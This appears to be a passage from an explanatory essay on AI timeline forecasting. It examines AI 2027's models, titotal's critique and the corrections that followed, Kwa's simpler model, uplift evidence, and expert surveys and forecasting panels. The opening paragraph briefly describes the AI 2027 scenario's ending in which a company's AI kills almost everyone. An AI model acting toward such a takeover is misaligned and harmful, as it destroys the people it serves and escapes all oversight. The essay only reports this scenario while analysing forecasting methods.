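METR's trend doesn't show how long AI's time horizon must become before AI can automate AI research, or how the trend would change as AI took over more of that research. The AI Futures Project tried to estimate both. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. In the story, AI takes over coding at a leading American company in early 2027, and superintelligence follows about a year later. In one ending, the company keeps racing and its AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and its AI turns out to be safe.

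### The superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, contains the argument for its timing and predicts when a company would first have a "superhuman coder". The company must be able to run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. Each copy must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The AI has to program experiments, but it doesn't have to decide which ones are worth running.

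Lifland explained the choice of milestone in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He thought AI might improve very quickly once it had automated AI research, and coding was the part of that research with a trend he could extrapolate.

### Extending the time horizon

The simpler of the two methods starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which in early 2025 had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic put the doubling time at 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's figures of 7 months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024.

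They disagreed widely about the threshold. Jurkovic thought a horizon of 1.5 months would be enough. Lifland thought an AI would need to do real-work tasks that take the best people six months. He translated this into 10 years on METR's easier scale, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years.

They were also unsure about the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, 45% to faster-than-exponential ("superexponential") growth and 10% to slower-than-exponential growth. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table uses the median inputs, with a start date of March 2025 and a working year of 2,000 hours.

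| | Jurkovic: 1.5 months | Lifland: 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed | 10 | 16.3 |
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | August 2027 | April 2028 |

Two adjustments together add about three months to each date. One adds around four months for AI to become fast and cheap enough, and the other subtracts about one month because companies' internal models are that far ahead of the ones they have released.

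None of these dates is in early 2027. The model produces a date that early by assuming that AI speeds up AI research. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the complete model with Lifland's median inputs gave January 2027 if each doubling takes less time than the last, and September 2028 if every doubling takes the same time. The assumed speed-up therefore brought his dates forward by about 18 months in the first case and almost three years in the second.

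### Adding up the gaps

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred a second method, which starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. The best AI scored about 0.6 in early 2025, roughly what a typical expert achieved in eight hours. They considered the benchmark saturated at 1.5, about the level of the best human. A curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026, but they used their own judgment for the final saturation dates. Lifland's 80% range for saturation ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

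An AI that gets top marks on RE-Bench could still be far from replacing engineers. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore listed the remaining gaps and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
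| Work without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The model then shortened these times to allow for AI's help with research. The median dates were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

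The forecasters had decent data only for task length and for cost and speed. Their estimates for the other gaps depend much more on judgment, and these account for most of the difference between Lifland's and FutureSearch's forecasts. *Comments on AI 2027* objects that this kind of forecast has a poor record, because people discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. The last row of the table allows for this, but nobody can calculate how large the allowance should be, and FutureSearch made it nearly five times as large as Jurkovic did.

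All three also adjusted their dates for things the models left out. Lifland moved to 2030, Jurkovic to 2028 and FutureSearch to 2033. According to *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch adjusted its date mainly because governments might intervene, a war might disrupt the industry, and companies might stumble or have other priorities.

### Why the story is set in 2027

The 2027 date predates the model. When the team began writing in 2024, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that is better than people at everything. In the AXRP interview, Lifland recalled Kokotajlo's reasoning that AI was already good at most things except long tasks that require planning and noticing mistakes. Companies had hardly begun to train AI for those tasks, so Kokotajlo thought a few more orders of magnitude of such training might be enough. Also, on every benchmark he could find, AI was on trend to reach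 the maximum score by the end of 2027.

By the time the team published, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

Lifland said that he finished the timelines forecast late in the project, and that it mainly explained the team's reasoning. It did shift his own view. Over the year before publication, his median for broadly superhuman AI moved from the mid-2030s to about 2031, partly because of METR's data. But the team did not run a model, get 2027 and then write a story about it. The model is an argument that 2027 was plausible, not that it was likely.

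### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code, much of it about the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, even before the model adds any help from AI. The hyperbolic curves that forecasters fitted to world population also reach infinity at a finite date.

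As a result, the forecast barely depends on the measured time horizon. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon had been one second instead of 15 minutes, AI would have been 900 times further from Lifland's threshold, and an exponential forecast would be 44 months later. The superexponential forecast would be only five months later, moving from April to September 2028. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to reject the curve, or at least its use for such low starting points.

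titotal also ran the model backward to see whether it matched the past. It implied that AI had already sped up research much more than Jurkovic himself believed, since he had estimated 3% to 30%. Its curves fitted METR's earlier measurements poorly too. Other curves fitted those measurements well but disagreed about the future. titotal drew two, each with three adjustable numbers, that were almost indistinguishable up to 2025. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached only a few months.

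titotal concluded that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with neither a strong theoretical justification nor a good record of matching data.

### What the authors changed

The team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The most important was a bug in how the code estimated AI's speedup of research between now and the arrival of the superhuman coder. For example, if AI makes progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end, the code gave a speedup of 3.06 halfway through instead of the intended 1.87. Fixing this bug alone moved the median forecast by about nine months.

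The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that all the corrections together, including some from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's first-method median from August 2027 to November 2029. They also lowered his probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve matched past data much better, though the exponential one matched it worse. The AI Futures Project admitted the improvement was luck, because it hadn't tested the model on past data before publishing it.

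They kept the superexponential curve and decided that they should have given it a probability above 45%. Lifland now puts it at about 90%. They had two main arguments.

- An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is possible, growth must at some point become faster than exponential.
- Long tasks have more skills in common than short ones do. Someone who can manage a 100-year project needs to learn little more to manage a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks may require many unrelated skills.

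These are fairly good reasons to expect the curve to bend eventually, but they don't show that it will bend by 2027. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked Lifland what made 2027 more reasonable than 2053, Lifland called this possibly the method's biggest limitation. He had estimated how hard various jumps in task length would be without looking at what his estimates implied for the curve, then chosen the curve that roughly matched them, giving some weight to how well it fitted past data. He said the other big limitation was that people disagree wildly about the threshold.

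The authors defended using such a model at all by replying that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Lifland gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school. The degree pays off over decades, so a person who ignores AI forecasts is in effect assuming that AI won't disrupt legal careers soon. He is right that refusing to forecast doesn't avoid the question. This justifies making some estimate, but it doesn't justify trusting this one. The median was corrected by 27 months within a year, which shows that the original deserved little confidence.

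### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced both methods with a single model. Its first milestone is the automated coder instead of the superhuman coder. The time horizon now grows with effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) instead of calendar time, so it grows more slowly if investment slows.

To forecast when coding will be automated, the model extends METR's time-horizon trend to the horizon the user thinks an automated coder needs. It then adjusts for slower growth in computing power and staff, AI's help with research, and doublings of the horizon that get easier or harder.

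**Automating research judgment.** Even if coding were instant, running the wrong experiments would waste computing power. The model therefore tracks "research taste", the ability to choose research directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes every human researcher at the company unnecessary. The stage is short if AI's judgment is already good when coding is automated, or if AI learns a lot from each experiment.

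The model then projects how progress accelerates once AI can improve itself without human help, up to the point of superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, outperforms the best humans by twice as much as the best humans outperform the typical professional.

The speed of the last stage depends on how quickly better judgment makes research more productive and how quickly useful ideas get harder to find. In the 2025 model, each doubling of research speed took about 30% less time than the one before. With Lifland's median inputs, the new model implies that each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only judgment were improving. If the first doubling takes six months, a 32-fold speed-up takes about 17 months under the old assumption and 45 under the new one.

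An explosion is still possible, since doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations and growing computing power helps in all of them. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year and a 43% chance that it would within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% because the model omits factors such as AI that designs and builds its own hardware.

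### Why the dates moved three to five years

With median inputs, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031. That is five years later than the old model's date if doubling times shrink, and just over three years later than its date if they stay constant. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference as follows.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps research less before it automates coding | 2 years |
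| New estimates of the time-horizon trend and other inputs | 1 year |
| Companies' computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labor | 1 year |

The first delay came partly from the bug and partly from an assumption the authors hadn't noticed they were making. They assumed that if AI doubled the research effort, software would improve twice as fast forever. This ignores Hanson's 1998 objection to Vinge that people make the easiest improvements first.

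Only about 0.6 years of the delay clearly came from new measurements of 80% time horizons, which had grown more slowly than predicted. The forecasters said that better modeling had changed their views more than new evidence had. The original dates were therefore too early mostly for reasons that they could have found in April 2025.

Lifland's own forecast moved less than his model's because he had never fully trusted the first model. The new model gave him a date of late 2030 for the automated coder, which he changed to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

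Kokotajlo kept his model's median of late 2029, though his intuition favored an earlier date. When he removed superexponential growth, the date moved to 2034, or to 2030 if he assumed that horizons doubled every four months. He suspected that growth had been fast since 2024 because companies were rapidly increasing one kind of training, and that they couldn't sustain that pace. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

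### Kwa's eight parameters

The new model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's time-horizon paper, found that changing one of them could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter determines how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Kwa thought the time horizon was too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the parameter precisely.

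In February 2026 he published a simpler, eight-parameter alternative in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It tracks the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, rather than time horizons. A rough version of the calculation goes like this.

1. In January 2026 AI can do 25% to 50% of the tasks. If it can do a share f, people have only the rest to do, so the effect is like having 1 / (1 − f) times as many staff. That is 1.33 to 2 times as many.
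2. The share follows an S-curve as effective compute grows. Going from 50% to 73% takes somewhere between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. The middle of Kwa's range implies about 17 times.
3. Algorithms become 5 times as efficient each year and computing power grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. A 17-fold increase takes about 13 months.
4. Going from 37.5% to 99% takes about five steps of this size, or a little under six years, which gives late 2031.

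Kwa's full model also lets these growth rates change, and its median date for 99% automation is in 2032. He was deliberately cautious in assuming that AI never automates all research and that doublings don't get easier. From this and similar models, he concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

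In this model, automating 99% of research has the same effect as a hundredfold increase in staff. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, that makes research only about 2.6 times as fast, because the extra staff have to share the same computers. Most of the growth in research output comes from computing power.

The agreement between the two models is weaker support than it might seem. Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Model. He spent about 15 hours on his version, called its inputs educated guesses, and doubted that anyone could test it against past data, since AI automated very little research before 2025.

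The AI Futures Project's side welcomed the simpler approach but thought its forecast of 99% automation before 2040 was implausibly confident. Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than his model's forecast. The two sides disagreed about whether measuring "uplift", meaning how much AI increases researchers' productivity, would narrow the range of dates. Both thought that by the end of 2026 it might be better to use uplift directly than to use time horizons.

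### The revision of spring 2026

The expected slowdown didn't come. Kokotajlo had written in December that continued growth in time horizons would move his forecast earlier, and in the spring his median for the automated coder moved to mid-2028. Lifland's median had already moved slightly earlier since December, to early 2032, and now moved to mid-2030. Their dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier.

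Kokotajlo and colleagues listed the reasons, which mix new data with new judgments.

| Change | Kind | Whose forecast |
|---|---|---|
| METR's revised set of tasks | New data | Both |
| Results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | New data | Both |
| Current doubling time cut from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) | Judgment based largely on that data | Both |
| Required horizon cut from three years to one | Judgment | Kokotajlo |

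Kokotajlo lowered the required horizon because Opus 4.6 impressed him. This is legitimate if a model with a 12-hour horizon turns out to be more useful than he expected, but nobody else can check how impressed he should have been. In December he had wondered whether the required horizon was one month or 100 years.

The lower threshold probably wasn't the main cause of the revision, because Lifland's date moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's and the update doesn't mention a lower threshold for Lifland. The faster doubling time and the new results, which other people can check, are more likely causes.

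The group also graded *AI 2027* against events so far and found that they had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI automates coding about 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace it would take 35 months, which gives March 2028 and fits Kokotajlo's new median.

This check is useful because AI 2027 set out a detailed story in advance. However, its authors graded their own work, and events up to early 2026 test only the easier part of the forecast. In the scenario, progress speeds up as AI takes over research. If that feedback is weaker than they assumed, real progress will fall further behind the scenario each month, and stretching the whole timeline by the same factor will give a date that is too early.

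### Has AI sped up AI research?

In the scenario, AI makes software progress 50% faster by early 2026. Kwa's estimates for January 2026 imply a much smaller speedup. If AI could do 37.5% of research tasks, the effect was like having 1.6 times the staff, but by his formula this made research only about 10% faster. The extremes of his ranges give speedups of 3% and 27%.

People at AI companies often report larger effects on their own work, but such reports can be badly wrong. In a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved greatly since then, so the trial is weak evidence of AI's effect in late 2026, but it is still a good reason not to rely on people's impressions.

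The sales figures are stronger evidence that AI programming tools are useful. By early February 2026, nine months after its release, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code was earning over $2.5 billion a year, and companies presumably wouldn't pay that much for something useless. But a tool can be valuable without speeding up AI research, especially if researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

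The strongest evidence of a large effect is METR's estimate that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The estimate is based on the models themselves, not on people's sense of their own productivity. Its weak point is that METR had to separate AI's effect from the effects of added computing power and staff, which would have sped the company up anyway.

### From August to November 2026

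In December 2025, Kokotajlo said he would much rather extrapolate uplift than time horizons if someone ran a good uplift study every six months. The following August, Lifland and colleagues added uplift and revenue to the model as further ways to estimate when AI would automate coding. Their forecast dates moved only slightly earlier, but they felt somewhat more confident in them.

The easiest method to follow extrapolates revenue. In its December post, the AI Futures Project estimated that the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, at the end of 2031. The project acknowledged that growth had leveled off in every earlier fast-growing technology sector. It still gave the method some weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work, though it didn't know what level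 of revenue would correspond to human-level AI.

On November 10, nineteen months after *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project returned to the scenario's year in its next update, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The original model had reached 2027 partly because of a bug and partly because it ignored diminishing returns, so the new forecast doesn't vindicate it. The new date also depends on an outside estimate of how much AI has already accelerated progress, and it is too early if that estimate is too high.

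## Surveys of researchers and forecasting panels

The AI Futures Project's forecasts depend on numbers that a few people chose, while a date from a survey combines the judgments of hundreds or thousands. Most respondents never explain how they reached their answers, so readers can't check a measure, a threshold or a linking assumption the way they can with Bostrom or Cotra. They have to trust that the respondents know enough about AI to make useful guesses, and that the errors roughly cancel.

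### How AI Impacts turns answers into a year

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. In 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could find who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered $50 for a response and heard from 2,778 people, or 15% of those they contacted. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would not be much more likely than others to take part. The survey takes about 15 minutes, which leaves respondents little time to work out a date.

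The main question is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents should ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Their answers become a date in four steps.

1. A random half of the respondents give the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half give its chance of existing within 10, 20 and 40 years.
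2. The researchers fit a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. It has only two adjustable numbers, so it often misses at least one of the points.
3. For each future year, they average the probabilities on all the curves.
4. The year in which this average reaches 50% is the survey's date.

The researchers can't average the years instead, because a few people answer "never", which the researchers enter as 100 million years. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found that for a similar question about automating every occupation, the mean wait for a 50% chance was 784,000 years, while the median was 70. He also found that the choice of curve hardly affects the final date.

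| Answers collected | Respondents | 50% date for every task (HLMI) | 50% date for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts published the last row in September 2026, but its respondents had not seen any of the models released in 2025 or 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about 10% of the researchers responded. The survey probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws on.

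Older surveys aren't directly comparable with this series. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) describe a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which respondents put a 50% chance at around 2040 to 2050, but its definition required only that machines match a typical human in most professions. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that its researchers changed the definition partly because they feared people had been imagining a fairly low level of performance. The later dates in 2016 are therefore weak evidence that AI researchers had become more pessimistic.

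A predicted date for HLMI is also different from a predicted date for the Singularity. In 2023 the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

### Every task or every occupation

Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. The predicted date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in all four surveys it is more than fifty years later. The raw answers from 2023, before any curve fitting, show the same contradiction.

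| Median answer in 2023 | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 | 30% |
| Every occupation | 70 | 2% |

AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random, so differences between the respondents are unlikely to explain the gap. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. Some respondents may think of physical work only when they read about occupations, or may estimate when companies will replace workers rather than when they could.

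The order of the questions could matter too. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job that they expect to be among the last to be automated. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, perhaps because they know how hard their own work is. Breaking a problem into parts usually helps forecasters, so the later date might be the more carefully considered one. But it might also be too late if respondents have just been thinking about the hardest job they can imagine.

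Asking for a year instead of a probability also changes the result. In 2023, respondents asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away (2040), while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away (2057). AI Impacts reports the average of the two groups' curves. Someone with a definite probability curve in mind would give matching answers, since both questions ask for points on that curve. People without one may take a hint from the numbers in the question, which psychologists call anchoring. If they are asked about 10, 20 and 40 years, for example, they may assume that 40 years is a reasonable time to wait.

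These effects are large compared with errors in a typical trend forecast. A thousandfold error in Bostrom's estimate of the brain's computing power moves his date by about 15 years, while replacing "tasks" with "occupations" moves a survey date by at least 56 years.

The change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is further evidence that most respondents weren't using a model. The date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. The dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved earlier by an average of only one year, and 11 of them moved later. Distant dates tend to move more than near ones, but if respondents had built up their forecasts from what AI could do, changes in the task dates should have accounted for more of the shift. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys and may have changed people's general impression of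 AI more than their view of any one task.

### Which survey date to quote

Adamczewski found that people report the earlier date for automating tasks far more often than the later date for automating occupations. To prevent this selective reporting, he combined the two questions and got a median of 2073. This date is a compromise between contradictory answers, so it isn't obviously more accurate than either. He also recommends not giving a single year, which is more useful advice. In his analysis, the typical expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

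The experts disagree widely. The middle half gave probabilities between 1% and 60% for 2048. Many were nearly certain that machines will be able to do every occupation by 2100, and many were nearly certain that they won't, so an average near 50% reflects the views of hardly any of them.

Definitions also get mixed up when people repeat the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports the 69-year gap but uses the older survey's description of HLMI, as able to do "most human professions" as well as a typical person. A reader would reasonably conclude that the gap comes from the difference between most jobs and all jobs.

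If AGI is defined loosely enough, some researchers will say it already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. About 22% said it already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. The sample is small, and 52% thought AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, which people are especially bad at predicting the date of.

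### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly and analyzes their reasons. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports their answers from April and May 2026.

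The panel's AGI has to be commercially available and meet two conditions.

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

This definition is demanding because AI fails it if it isn't good enough at even one office job. It is easier to meet than HLMI in other ways, because it leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost more than people.

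The panelists forecast this event indirectly. They gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it did. The median probability was 80% among both experts and superforecasters, and the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

A headline such as "experts expect AGI in 2050" omits the condition that AGI comes at all. An 80% chance of AGI this century and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all make a 40% chance by 2050. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. The experts' conditional probability is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so interpolating between those dates gives an unconditional median of about 2057. This is only approximate because it combines medians from separate questions.

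The panel's date is later than AI Impacts' latest date for HLMI, even though HLMI also covers plumbing and surgery. Some of the difference may come from the choice of experts, and some from the requirement that most panelists agree, which could take years after the technology exists.

An earlier tournament, in 2022, rewarded accuracy and had participants write down their reasons. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060, compared with 2046 for the nine AI specialists. Discussion didn't reliably bring forecasts closer together. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that, on the question of when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, the spread of the superforecasters' dates fell by 42% during the tournament, while the specialists' spread tripled. With so few specialists, one or two people changing their minds could have caused that increase.

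### What Metaculus counts as general AI

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts, revise them at any time and earn points for accuracy. In its question about the first "weakly general AI", users forecast when someone will build, test and publicly announce a single system that can do all of the following.

- Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition.
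- Get at least 90% on a test of common sense in which it has to work out what an ambiguous word refers to.
- Match the top quarter of students on the SAT's mathematics section, working from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams.
- Learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms of it in under 100 hours of play.

In July 2026 the median was August 2028. These conditions are much easier to check than HLMI, but they also make the date harder to interpret. Developers train language models on a large part of the internet, which presumably includes more than ten SAT exams, so a model could be good enough at mathematics and still not qualify. The date depends partly on whether anyone bothers to build and test a system that follows the rules.

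A second question, about the first "general AI system", requires a longer and harder Turing test, strong results in programming and many academic subjects, and a robot that can assemble a model car from its instructions. The median forecast was about 2031 at the end of 2024 and October 2032 in July 2026, roughly six years away both times. The AI Impacts date moved earlier over its last two editions, so a reader could find support for a trend towards earlier or later dates by choosing the source.

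### How the short-range forecasts turned out

Nobody can score forecasts for 2050 yet, but some of the same groups have made forecasts whose dates have passed. Levermore (2023) checked the 2016 survey's predictions about narrow tasks. By his count, the researchers had expected AI to reach 9 milestones by then, and it had reached 10. Their Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. A forecaster who is 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time would also score 0.21.

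Levermore also tested whether the researchers had been too optimistic or too pessimistic. Their score would have been 0.26 if they had predicted every milestone 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if they had predicted them sooner by the same factor. They had therefore judged the overall speed of progress on these tasks about right.

Metaculus has a similar record. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* reports a combined score of 0.207 for the site's users on yes-or-no questions about AI. The two scores come from different questions, so they don't show which group forecasts better.

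The Forecasting Research Institute's panelists have recently been too cautious. In spring 2026, they forecast how far the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks would rise by the end of the year from a baseline of 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In another 2026 report, the institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

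The experts' next forecast looks even more cautious. They gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, while the superforecasters said 2028. Getting there from 3.1 hours takes 1.4 doublings, or about nine months at METR's slower rate since 2019 and six months at its rate since 2023. The experts' two forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026 requires a doubling about every seven months, but then taking until 2030 to reach eight hours means that each later doubling takes at least two and a half years. Someone who expects a sudden slowdown could give both answers, but would need a reason to expect it so soon.

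If the panelists expect trends to slow sooner than they do, the same habit probably affects their AGI dates, and 2050 is more likely to be too late than too early. The evidence doesn't show by how much. AI has improved faster on benchmarks than in real work, and someone who underestimated METR's results could still be right that automating every office job will take decades.

Good short-range forecasts don't validate long-range ones either. Researchers surveyed in 2016 accurately judged the speed of progress on narrow tasks, but later respondents moved the predicted date for HLMI 19 years earlier. Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't solve this problem, because the result comes decades after the forecast.

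### Many guesses instead of one model

The strongest argument for surveys is that they are less fragile than models. One programming error helped make the first AI 2027 forecast more than two years too early, whereas a single mistake can barely change an average of 2,000 people's answers. Surveys also include researchers who would never publish a date, and people who do publish one tend to expect AI about a decade sooner than those who don't. AI Impacts argues that governments have to act on some guess anyway, and that many informed guesses are better than an unstated one. It agrees that a trustworthy quantitative model would be better still.

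Averaging forecasts removes errors only if those errors are independent. These respondents read the same papers, use the same products and get no feedback on their long-range dates, so a larger sample doesn't remove the mistakes they share. With 2,778 respondents, Grace and colleagues could measure the average opinion quite precisely, but that opinion could still be wrong by decades.

Selection bias could make the predicted dates too early or too late. Optimists about AI are more likely to work on it, which would make the dates too early. But researchers who studied in Asia expect HLMI 11 years sooner than others and were less likely to respond, which makes the dates slightly too late. The latest survey is also missing many people who work on the most advanced systems. They may know about progress that others haven't seen, but they also chose to work at companies trying to build AGI.
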